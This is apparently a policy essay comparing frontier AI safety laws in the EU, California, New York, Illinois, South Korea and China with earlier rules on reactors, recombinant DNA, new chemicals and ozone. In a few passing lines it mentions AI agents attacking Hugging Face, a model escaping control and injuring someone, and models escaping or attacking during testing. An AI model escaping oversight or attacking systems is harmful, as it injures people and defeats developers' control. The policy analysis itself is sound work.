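### Voluntary promises at the White House

The Trump administration relied on voluntary arrangements. In June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Leading companies agreed to a procedure in August, but the government did not publish it (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

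On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord's name refers to AI in general, as Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

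IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four promises. Each company is to:

- monitor its models during training and use, with controls against cyber, biological and chemical dangers and against unintended hacking;
- give an internal team the power to check those controls and get problems fixed;
- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of oversight.

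These promises cover some things SB 53 leaves out, notably the outside auditor and controls during training. But the accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties, so the government cannot fine a company for ignoring it. Trump called it "morally binding". The text says "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law eventually.

If a large developer copied the promises into its safety framework, state law could give them some force, as it can with the Seoul commitments. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would probably stop state law from doing this, but it would impose a federal audit duty instead.

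### One national rule or several

The industry mainly argues that companies cannot reasonably follow a patchwork of state laws. The trade group CCIA counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimates that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws generally, so it is weak evidence of what the three frontier laws cost.

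Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, gave a better example at the December panel. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do it. The FRONTIER Act would not solve this problem, because Section 9 leaves laws protecting minors to the states.

The frontier laws' reporting deadlines do not conflict in this way. Suppose a developer learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that it has lost control of a model and that the model has injured someone. New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours, by Thursday morning. California allows 15 days, until 16 March. A developer that files all its reports by Thursday morning complies with all three laws, because none of the states prohibits a report that another requires.

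The remaining problem is that the company has to deal with three agencies, which may ask different questions or interpret the same words differently. This duplication is a modest nuisance for a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

The argument from interstate effects is stronger. A developer normally trains one model for the whole country, so a rule that California makes about training affects people in Texas, who had no vote on it. An engineered epidemic would also spread across state borders. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This is a reason for Congress to pass a good law, but it does little to justify removing the state laws before Congress has done so.

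Defenders of state rules emphasise that Congress has not acted. On 24 September a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked it to regulate AI while keeping the states' ability to oversee the industry, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", whose experiments can guide federal lawmakers. The FRONTIER Act partly supports this view, since its 72-hour deadline and company register closely resemble New York's and its annual audit resembles Illinois's. But Illinois's audits do not start until 2028, so Congress would be copying untried designs.

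Congress could also reduce the duplication without overriding state laws. The FRONTIER Act's reporting rule would probably qualify as a federal substitute under SB 53, since it has a shorter deadline than California's rule and covers more incidents.

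## What made it possible to legislate early

Six governments adopted rules for frontier models before any catastrophe. Britain and the US Congress had much the same information but passed none. Comparing these cases gives some idea of which conditions mattered, although the comparison is weaker because the governments also copied one another.

### How a problem reaches lawmakers

*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises the political scientist John Kingdon's influential 1984 theory of policy change. Kingdon argued that policy changes when officials notice a problem, somebody has a solution ready, and the political mood allows it, all at the same time. The short period when this happens is a policy window. He thought most problems need "a little push" to get attention, often from a focusing event such as a disaster.

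Kingdon also counted "a powerful symbol that catches on" as a focusing event. Birkland, who studies disaster policy, considers this too broad. His 1997 definition covers sudden, rare events that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. Even this definition doesn't require deaths, because the event may reveal only that harm is possible. DeLeo and colleagues add that a single event seldom opens a policy window. It usually takes repeated experience, which can include that of neighbouring governments.

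Acting before a disaster is politically unattractive because the costs come first and the benefits later, as *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) points out. The precautionary principle is meant to counter this. At the Rio summit in 1992, governments agreed that scientific uncertainty should not delay "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage, an argument that works best when the measures are cheap.

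An enabler is a condition that made it politically possible to adopt a safety rule before a disaster. The research and the debates over the AI laws suggest nine candidates:

| Enabler | Meaning | Evidence that it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Credible warnings | Scientists or insiders describe the danger in advance | The law names the same dangers |
| Demonstration without a disaster | An event shows what the technology can do | Lawmakers start or change a bill soon afterwards |
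| Regret | Lawmakers think they regulated an earlier technology too late | They cite it when they defend the law |
| Voluntary precautions | Leading companies already do much of what the rule requires | The rule matches their practice |
| Few, identifiable firms | The rule burdens a handful of known companies | Other companies stay out of the fight |
| Support from some of those firms | A company that must obey the rule endorses it | The endorsement changes the outcome |
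| A bill in progress | Lawmakers can add the rule to a bill already before them | The rule arrives as an amendment |
| Public opinion | Voters want the rule | Outcomes follow fairly worded polls |
| Rivalry or imitation | Governments compete with or copy one another | One law borrows from another |

### Warnings and ChatGPT

The findings at the start of SB 53 list hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as possible dangers of advanced AI, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The findings cite Newsom's expert report and testimony at legislative hearings. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers the same dangers, so the warnings evidently shaped what the law regulates.

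Expert warnings only partly explain why these laws passed. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047, and Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* cited a survey in which 70% of AI researchers wanted their field to give safety more priority. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. Britain has an institute that tests models and warns ministers, but it has no frontier AI law. South Korea passed one although the responsible ministry had said almost nothing about catastrophe.

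Leicht thinks warnings can even backfire. He argues that campaigners used the threat of AI-designed pathogens to make the danger vivid, then lost credibility when evidence suggested that models at the time gave little help in creating them. He wrote this five months before Anthropic added its precautionary safeguards to Claude Opus 4, so the campaigners may just have been early.

ChatGPT fits Kingdon's idea of a powerful symbol. It showed officials and the public at about the same time what language models could do, and China published draft rules within five months of its release. But ChatGPT was equally famous in London and Washington, so it helps explain why governments took up the subject in 2023, but not why only some of them passed laws.

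Later demonstrations had more specific effects. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that New York's legislators added their rule on distilled models because of DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. After Anthropic gave a few organisations access to Mythos in April 2026, the White House briefly considered a government review of the most capable models before release. The order that followed in June made the reviews voluntary.

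### Regret over social media

The Los Angeles Times (2024) argued in an August editorial that California should regulate AI early because lawmakers were "still playing catch-up on data privacy" and trying to limit harm from social media. Wiener made a similar case to Fortune (2024), citing Congress's failure to act on either issue.

The argument did not save SB 1047, the bill it was used to defend, and none of SB 53's sixteen findings mentions social media. Regret over social media gave California's politicians a good answer to why they would not wait for Congress, but there is little sign that it was decisive.

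### What the companies already did

SB 53's sponsors called its requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing" (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 53*, 2025). This was true of the most careful developers. But CSIS cites a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangers such as bioterrorism. SB 53 probably required more than the other four were doing.

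A sponsor's description of a bill is weak evidence. Senator Scott Wiener called SB 1047 a "light touch" measure that codified the companies' commitments, although the bill allowed punitive damages, which no company had volunteered to pay. In the press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he said that SB 53 also codified the companies' commitments, and that claim was better justified.

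The laws also affect few companies. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI listed three models trained with more than 10^26 operations and about fifteen trained with between 10^25 and 10^26. The true numbers are probably higher, since developers rarely publish their training compute.

A law that targets few companies can be harder to pass, because each company has a lot to lose and can afford lobbyists. Having few targets helps only if no one else opposes the law, and others did oppose SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz warned in an open letter that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and hurt small businesses, according to Fortune (2024). A year later, the official list of SB 53's opponents contained eight business groups but no AI developer or venture capital firm. The Chamber of Progress, whose objections the Senate analysis quotes, was still objecting to a $100 million cost threshold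 that the final bill did not contain. The list understates the opposition, because trade groups speak for their members and OpenAI had lobbied Newsom directly.

Support from individual developers mattered less than one might expect. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though Anthropic leaned towards it by the end and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported it. Companies also change their positions. OpenAI called for licensing of powerful models in 2023, opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and asked California for stricter rules in 2026. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 probably made it easier for Newsom to sign, but legislators had already softened the bill by then.

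### What voters wanted

Polls on SB 1047 differed widely. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, ran the *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), and a co-sponsor of the bill commissioned YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) found more opposition than support. For a fourth poll, the institute agreed the wording with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation, and published the results as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

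| Poll | Voters | Wording | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July 2024 | California | Safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm, with arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, 9–12 August 2024 | 1,005 in California | Fines for startups that ignore "orders from state bureaucrats" | 28% | 46% |
| AI Policy Institute with Ball, 13–14 September 2024 | 1,018 in California | The bill's main duties, with arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |
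| YouGov, September 2024 | 1,136 nationwide | Sign it or reject it, with no undecided share | 80% | 20% |

Rosenblatt's question was misleading because the bill covered only new models that cost more than $100 million to train, and few small startups could afford to train one. The poll with Ball, the most trustworthy of the four, suggests that most Californian voters liked the bill after hearing it explained.

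National polls show that the public wants stronger AI safety rules than it has. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% of adults wanted to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred speed with fewer rules, and 72% wanted independent experts to test models. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* found that 86% of likely voters favoured a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. A month later, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* found 80% support for a federal power to block risky systems.

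Newsom vetoed SB 1047 although it was popular, so public opinion did not decide these questions. He took little risk because few people choose a governor for his AI policy. Even the AI Policy Institute, which has every reason to emphasise public concern, admitted in 2024 that AI was "less salient" than other issues. Public opinion probably made it awkward for politicians to oppose every rule but left them free to choose a mild one.

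### Bills in progress and other governments

The EU and South Korea each included the duties for powerful models in a much larger bill, so neither had to find time and a majority for a separate law on catastrophic risk. China's regulators could act under existing laws.

Imitation is easiest to see in the United States. In his signing statement, Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and New York and Illinois adopted much of it within ten months. In September 2026 the sponsors of the three laws (Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech) jointly called on AI companies to agree on a safety pact, as KTVU reported in *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

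CSIS describes "coevolution", in which the same companies, experts and campaign groups took part in several debates at once, so it would be wrong to say that everyone copied the EU. Bengio supported SB 1047 and later chaired the group that worked on risk mitigation for the EU's Code of Practice. Rishi Bommasani helped lead the Code's work on transparency and co-wrote California's expert report.

International rivalry encouraged some governments to regulate and discouraged others. South Korea's ministry wanted rules partly because the United States and the EU already had some. The Trump administration cited competition with China as a reason to have fewer rules, and Britain delayed its bill to stay close to Washington.

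### Measures that passed and measures that did not

California's SB 1047 and SB 53 are the closest thing to a controlled experiment. They had the same author and compute threshold, went to the same governor, and each received 29 or 30 votes in the state Senate. The main differences were the content of the bills and the expert report that Newsom commissioned between them.

Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* said that the experts mostly recommended policies Newsom had just vetoed, without seriously discussing legal liability. That overstates the similarity, because the experts also left out the release ban and the shutdown requirement. But Newsom was willing to sign the parts they kept, which suggests that he had objected mainly to the parts they left out. The experts' report also gave him a respectable reason to change course, and SB 53's sponsors cited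 it in support of nearly every duty in the bill.

In New York, Governor Hochul signed both the strict version of the RAISE Act and its mild replacement within about three months, so a change in public opinion or expert warnings is unlikely to explain the difference between them. The replacement was closer to what companies already did, and it followed California's SB 53, which had not yet become law when New York's legislature passed the strict version. The legislature had passed that version easily, as California's had passed SB 1047. In both states the governor was the obstacle, perhaps because voters blame governors when companies leave.

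South Korea and Britain both hosted AI safety summits and wanted to attract AI companies. South Korea passed a law even though its parties had just impeached the president, because nearly everyone wanted something in the bill. Britain did not, although its government had promised a law and had a large parliamentary majority. British ministers had no bill with such broad appeal, and they then planned to include copyright in the legislation, which gave film studios and musicians a reason to fight over it.

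Congress also had bills, but they combined safety duties with a ban on state rules. The ban antagonized state politicians and had little public support. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 16% of voters would bar states from regulating AI. The state bills were also easier to pass than any federal one, because one party controlled both the legislature and the governor's office in California, New York and Illinois.

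The table leaves out enablers that were present in nearly every case, such as ChatGPT and expert warnings, and enablers that nobody can score consistently, such as company support.

| Measure | Few companies covered | Leading companies already did most of it voluntarily | Bill or powers already available | Influence of other governments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | No | No | Yes | Little sign | Adopted |
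| EU duties for the most capable models | Yes | Partly | Yes | G7 code | Adopted |
| South Korea, Article 32 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | EU and United States | Adopted |
| California, SB 1047 | Yes | Partly | No | Biden's compute threshold | Vetoed |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Biden's compute threshold | Adopted |
| New York, first RAISE Act | Yes | Partly | No | SB 1047 | Signed, then replaced |
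| New York, final RAISE Act | Yes | Mostly | Yes | California | Adopted |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes | Partly | No | California | Adopted |
| Britain's promised bill | Yes | Mostly, as announced | No | Waited for Washington | Not introduced |
| US Congress, FRONTIER Act | Yes | Partly | No | State laws | Not passed by early December 2026 |

### Did only cheap rules pass early?

CSIS concludes that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. A fair test of this conclusion must judge how demanding a bill is separately from whether it passed. A reasonable measure is whether the bill would require a careful developer to spend much more than before or give up control over a decision.

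SB 53 and the final RAISE Act place a light burden on companies. They require new reports, but the company still decides when to release a model. SB 53 was also cheap for California, whose Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on eight posts.

Illinois is a partial exception because its annual audit gives outsiders access to records that a company would rather keep private, yet no member of the Illinois House voted against the bill. Companies still make their own decisions about releasing models.

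The EU is a stronger counterexample. Its rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law, with larger fines and a power to withdraw models, and they were adopted despite resistance from France, Germany and Italy. But when Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, the Code of Practice did not exist yet, so nobody knew exactly what compliance would involve, and a law is easier to vote for when nobody can calculate its cost. Experts also told CSIS that European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome.

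China does not fit the hypothesis at all. Its procedure applies to hundreds of services and can delay a launch for months. The government could impose this procedure because it already controlled online content and companies could hardly campaign against the requirement. The Trump administration also acted quickly when it could use an existing power. CSIS reports that the administration issued an export control directive in June 2026 that blocked foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

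Where companies can openly fight a bill, no government has yet required official approval to release a frontier model. This narrower hypothesis fits the evidence better than the simple one, which is false. Low cost does not guarantee success. Britain's original plan was only to turn voluntary agreements into law, and it has not succeeded.

Another possible explanation for the American pattern is that the governors disliked the bills' vagueness as much as their cost, since SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act both relied on the undefined phrase "unreasonable risk". Companies opposed both the vagueness and the cost, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

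### Too many explanations for ten cases

The table has only ten cases, but nine enablers that are each present or absent can combine in 512 ways, so many different explanations would fit the cases equally well. Some entries are also judgements by someone who already knows the result.

New York and Illinois took most of their text from California's law, so the three laws are not independent cases and may be closer to one success than to three. Every case came after ChatGPT's release, so no one can say whether ChatGPT was necessary for early legislation.

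The causes of new laws will be hard to separate. Michigan's legislature is considering a bill, H.B. 4668, that requires outside audits and could cover cheaper models than California's SB 53 does. In June 2026, CSIS expected that legislators might weaken the bill, as California's had weakened SB 53. A month later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack meets Birkland's definition of a focusing event because it was sudden, it revealed the possibility of worse harm, and officials learned of it at about the same time as the public. If Michigan now keeps the audit requirement, the cause could be the attack, the example of Illinois, or both.

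## How far the duties reach, and which earlier rules they resemble

Of the enacted frontier AI laws, only the EU's and China's clearly provide for taking a dangerous model off the market. The American state laws and South Korea's Act rely mostly on documents, incident reports and modest fines. Earlier safety rules that governments adopted before a disaster varied just as widely. In the United States, nobody could run a nuclear reactor without a licence, but a company that wanted to make a new chemical only had to notify the government and wait 90 days.

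### The laws side by side

In this table, a "large developer" has annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates.

| Law | Models and firms covered | Training and internal use | Who sets the safety standard | Who checks | Can an authority block or withdraw a model? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act | Models presumed to carry systemic risk above 10^25 operations, from any provider | Training, if the model later goes on sale; purely internal models disputed | The company, subject to the Commission | AI Office; outside evaluators under the Code | After release, yes | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
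| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations; main duties for large developers | Internal use, through the framework and summaries; training only in part | The company | No routine check; attorney general can sue | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | The company, with details from a state office | State office reviews reports; attorney general can sue | Only for failing to register | $1 million, then $3 million |
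| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | The company | Auditor hired by the company; attorney general can sue | Only for failing to register | $1 million, then $3 million |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Above 10^26 operations, state of the art and seriously risky | Probably only for systems later offered in the country | The company, under ministry instructions still in draft | Ministry | No approval needed, but the ministry can order a company to stop a violation | 30 million won (about $20,000), with fines deferred |
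| China, Interim Measures | Generative AI services for the public, with no size threshold | No | Government, mainly for content | The company tests; the internet regulator reviews | Yes, before and after release | Depends on other laws; regulators can suspend the service |

*Article 93* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall its model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses, but the article does not let officials switch the model off themselves. Before making a request, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider then offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising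 to change their conduct. A binding promise about one model could be much more precise than anything in the Act.

It remains disputed whether the EU's duties cover models that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that if they don't, the Act would still apply to internal systems that run on weaker, more specialised models, but not to those that run on general-purpose models, which could be more dangerous. Lawmakers probably did not intend this, though a court might still read the text that way.

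The state laws cover internal use more clearly but also have exclusions. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces a definition of catastrophic risk that excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that anyone could find "in a substantially similar form" without an AI model. Under this definition, a model creates no catastrophic risk by repeating a chemistry textbook, but it probably does if it combines facts from two hundred papers into a working plan for a weapon that nobody had published. New York and Illinois copied both exclusions. California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

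Illinois has the most detailed rules on outside checks. An earlier version of the law, the General Assembly's engrossed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives auditors access to unredacted documents. It bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars audit fees that depend on the result. The auditor must describe any material deviation from the law and may recommend improvements.

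### What the maximum fines amount to

Anthropic said in May 2026 that its annual revenue run rate had passed $47 billion, or about $89,000 a minute. At that rate, California's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation equals about eleven minutes of revenue, and South Korea's maximum equals about 13 seconds. The EU's maximum of 3% of annual revenue would be about $1.4 billion.

These figures give only a sense of scale, because a run rate is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. The European Commission's *Article 101* bases the fine on turnover in the preceding financial year, which can be far lower for a fast-growing company. If that turnover had been a tenth of the run rate, or $4.7 billion, the maximum fine would be $141 million.

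The Commission must also find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access to a model, but Article 101 applies the 3% limit to those violations too. He also notes that the EU's digital services law allows fines of up to 6% of turnover and its data protection law up to 4%, so the AI fines are not unusually high for Europe.

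A company deciding whether to delay a release would compare the fine with the cost of the delay. Suppose a developer with revenue of $47 billion a year expects a new model to raise its sales by 1%, and has promised in its safety framework to run a test that would take another two weeks. Waiting would cost about $18 million in lost sales, while the maximum fine in California for skipping the test would be $1 million. The fine alone gives the developer little reason to wait, though it might still do so because a court could count several violations or customers could lose trust.

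### What makes a precedent strong or weak

A precedent here is an earlier rule adopted before a catastrophe. It is strong if it limited the dangerous activity itself and let an authority refuse or stop that activity, and weak if it mainly required notice, disclosure or precautions that the company chose. The size of the fine matters less, because even a large fine for failing to file a document does not limit the activity.

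Four earlier rules show the range: US reactor licensing from 1954, the 1976 US guidelines on recombinant DNA, the 1976 US law on new chemicals, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

### Licences for reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors, which a 1946 act had reserved for the government. Section 101 made it illegal to possess or use a reactor without a licence. A company needed a construction permit from the Atomic Energy Commission and then, once it had built the plant, a licence to operate it. The Commission could not issue a licence if it thought doing so would be "inimical" to national security or public health and safety.

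The Commission could inspect plants and suspend or revoke licences, and a person who wilfully broke the law could go to prison. No civil power station had yet harmed the public, although the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what a nuclear weapon could do.

The power to refuse affected what was built. In 1964 the Commission's staff concluded that Bodega Head, a site near the San Andreas Fault in California, was unsuitable for a reactor, and the utility gave up the project. But the Commission also promoted nuclear power and could be too lenient. In 1956 its own advisory committee doubted that anyone yet knew enough to show that the Fermi reactor, planned near Detroit, would be safe. The Commission issued the construction permit anyway. The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961 because the company would still have to prove the reactor safe before operating it. Part of the reactor's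 fuel melted in 1966, without harming the public.

Congress and the regulators mostly tightened the system over time. Congress made public hearings and expert reviews compulsory in 1957, though the same act limited the industry's liability for accidents. A 1974 law moved licensing to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the commission required better training, equipment and emergency plans.

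The American officials who first licensed nuclear reactors had two advantages that AI regulators lack. The government had built the first reactors and employed many of the experts, whereas most expertise in frontier AI is in the companies. The 1954 Act also relaxed a ban on private ownership, so companies gained a new right in exchange for accepting a licence. A licence for frontier models would take away a freedom that developers already have.

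### Guidelines for recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared they might create a new disease by accident. Nobody was known to have fallen ill from such work, but in 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop certain experiments, and scientists discussed the risks at a conference at Asilomar, California, the following year.

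The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, issued its guidelines in June 1976. They prohibited some experiments, including work with genes for potent toxins and the deliberate release of modified organisms. They sorted the permitted experiments by risk and required a level of containment for each, ranging from good practice in an ordinary laboratory to airlocks and sealed cabinets. Some experiments also had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory.

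Local committees reviewed the work, and the NIH could refuse or withdraw funding. In 1981 it withdrew some funding from Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had tried recombinant DNA on patients abroad without the required approval. The guidelines did not bind private companies that took no federal money. Congress considered bills to cover these companies but passed none, although the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines compulsory for everyone doing such research there.

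The NIH relaxed its guidelines from 1978 onwards, as experience and further experiments suggested that most of the work was much safer than people had feared. This somewhat eases the worry that an early law will become entrenched. But the NIH could revise its guidelines without Congress, while California's legislature would have to amend SB 53.

### Notices for new chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical. The agency could extend the review to 180 days. If it did nothing, the company could go ahead.

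The EPA could restrict or block a chemical, but it first had to explain why the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, often with little evidence. The company had to hand over safety data it already held but did not have to run tests before giving notice. Violations could bring civil penalties of up to $25,000 a day, court orders and criminal penalties. Older chemicals had already done serious harm (vinyl chloride had caused fatal liver cancers in factory workers), but the notices covered substances that nobody had yet sold.

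In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that only about 15% of the notices included health or safety test data. The EPA had reviewed about 32,000 new chemicals since 1979 and taken some action to reduce the risks of about 3,500. The reviews therefore did some good, but officials had to judge most chemicals by comparing them with better-known ones of similar structure.

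Congress tightened the rule only in 2016, forty years after passing the original law. Since then, the EPA has had to assess the risk of each new chemical and reach a decision before a company can start production. Previously, a company could go ahead if the agency did not respond.

### Limits on ozone-destroying chemicals

The Montreal Protocol limited the production and consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The treaty therefore came after environmental damage had appeared, but before scientists had firmly established the cause or found the feared rise in skin cancers.

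The 1987 Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it to 80% and later 50% of those levels. Each government had to keep its own industry within the national limit, and no international body approved individual factories. Countries in the treaty also had to ban imports of CFCs from countries outside it.

Governments tightened the treaty quickly. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 industrial countries moved the date up to 1996. The protocol made this easier by letting a two-thirds majority tighten existing limits, provided it represented at least half of the parties' total consumption. The new limits bound every party without further ratification.

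### How the AI laws compare

| Rule | Limits the activity itself? | Can an authority refuse or stop it? | Who sets the standard? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor licensing, 1954 | Yes | Yes, before construction and operation | Federal commission | Strong |
| NIH guidelines, 1976 | Yes, in federally funded research | Yes, by refusing funds | NIH | Strong, with a large gap |
| New-chemicals notices, 1976 | Only if the agency acts | Yes, but the agency must make the case | The agency, case by case | Weak, with a reserve power |
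| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Yes | National governments, which had to enforce the limits | The treaty's parties | Strong |
| EU, AI Act | Only if the Commission acts | Yes, mainly after release | The company, subject to the Commission | Between weak and strong |
| American state laws | No | No, apart from registration | The company | Weak |
| South Korea, Article 32 | No | Only by ordering a company to correct a violation | The company, under ministry instructions | Weak |
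| China, Interim Measures | Yes, for public services | Yes | Government | Strong in form, weak on catastrophic risk |

The EU's AI Act most resembles the chemicals law of 1976. Under both, a company notifies an authority and can go ahead unless the authority objects. One important improvement in the AI Act is that the company has to test its model and assess the risks whether or not it already has data. But the AI Act has no waiting period. A company normally sends its model report by the day of release, while the EPA had at least 90 days to study a new chemical. The AI Office does learn earlier that a powerful model is coming, because the company must notify it within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold, but that notice doesn't show whether the model is dangerous.

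Before the AI Office could require a company to reduce a model's risk, its evaluation would also have to raise a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The EPA struggled with a similar burden even though it had far more staff. Christoph cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. With enough evaluators, the EU could make its law work much like a strong precedent, at least for models on the European market.

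Another reason for hope is that a harmonised EU standard could set firmer limits than the Code of Practice, although companies will try to influence it as well. Companies can rely on the Code only until the EU publishes such a standard, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. A company that follows the standard will then be presumed to comply with the duties it covers.

The American state laws are weak precedents, and they give officials even less power to stop an activity than the chemicals law did. The EPA could block a substance, but no official in California, New York or Illinois can block a model because it is dangerous. The registration rules in New York and Illinois only superficially resemble the rule for reactors, because a developer mostly has to supply names, addresses and contacts, whereas a reactor's owner had to show that the plant was safe.

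SB 53 differs from the NIH guidelines mainly in who decides on the precautions. The NIH told laboratories which experiments they could not do and how to contain the rest, while California requires developers to write their own rules and follow them. The state laws bind private companies, which the NIH guidelines largely did not cover. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* instead exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI, which is sensible while hardly any university can afford a frontier model.

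The state laws are also better timed than the chemicals law, which exempted small quantities used only for research. An AI model can escape or attack somebody while its developer is still testing it, so a rule that applies only from the point of sale comes too late for some of the worst dangers. Reactor licensing started before construction, and the NIH guidelines applied to experiments. California's duties on internal use come closer to these early controls than anything in China's law, though they require only a plan and some confidential summaries.

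South Korea's Article 32 is a weak precedent, and its penalty is even weaker. Its strongest feature is that companies must send their risk assessments to the ministry, which can order them to correct violations. But a company might not violate the article by honestly assessing a dangerous model and then releasing it. Like the old Atomic Energy Commission, the ministry also promotes the industry it supervises. Congress eventually decided that one agency should not do both jobs for nuclear power.

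China's procedure is the only one that works much like a reactor licence, because in practice a company waits for clearance before offering a chatbot to the public. It is a strong precedent for giving officials the power to refuse a release, but they use that power mainly to control content and do little with it to address catastrophic risks.

Regulators can approve a technology case by case before the science settles, but only if they have experts who can judge each case. The Atomic Energy Commission licensed reactors for years before it adopted its general design criteria in 1971, and until then its experts judged each plant largely on its own merits. A defender of the lighter laws could object that a licence needs a standard and that nobody has an accepted test for a safe AI model, but this history suggests that the objection is weaker than it sounds. Most of the authorities with legal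 powers over AI lack the necessary experts. Britain's AI Security Institute has some of them, but it has no power to refuse approval.

### Is disclosure only the first stage?

The best argument for the mild state laws is that they are meant to lead to better ones. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policies. This argument depends on disclosure producing useful evidence and on legislators then acting on it.

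With the ozone treaties, an agreement that mostly produced information quickly led to strict limits. The Vienna Convention, signed in March 1985, committed governments to cooperate on research and exchange information about the ozone layer but set no limits on CFCs. The Montreal Protocol, which did set limits, followed thirty months later. Governments then used regular scientific assessments to decide whether to tighten it.

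Two differences make the comparison with the Montreal Protocol less encouraging for California. Much of the evidence about ozone came from scientists at universities and public institutes, who could measure the atmosphere without a chemical company's permission, but outsiders cannot measure an unreleased AI model in the same way. Governments could also tighten the Protocol's limits by a vote under rules they had already accepted, whereas California and New York would probably each need a new statute to limit what a developer does.

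The chemicals law counts against the argument. It also began with notices, and officials expected to learn from them, but most companies sent no test data because the law did not require them to create any. Congress took forty years to change the basic procedure, and in that time having a law may have made a better one seem less urgent.

SB 53 should produce more information than those notices did, because it requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish a summary of the results. But each developer chooses its own tests, and if its documents are vague, California could end up as the EPA did, with many submissions and too little information to act on.

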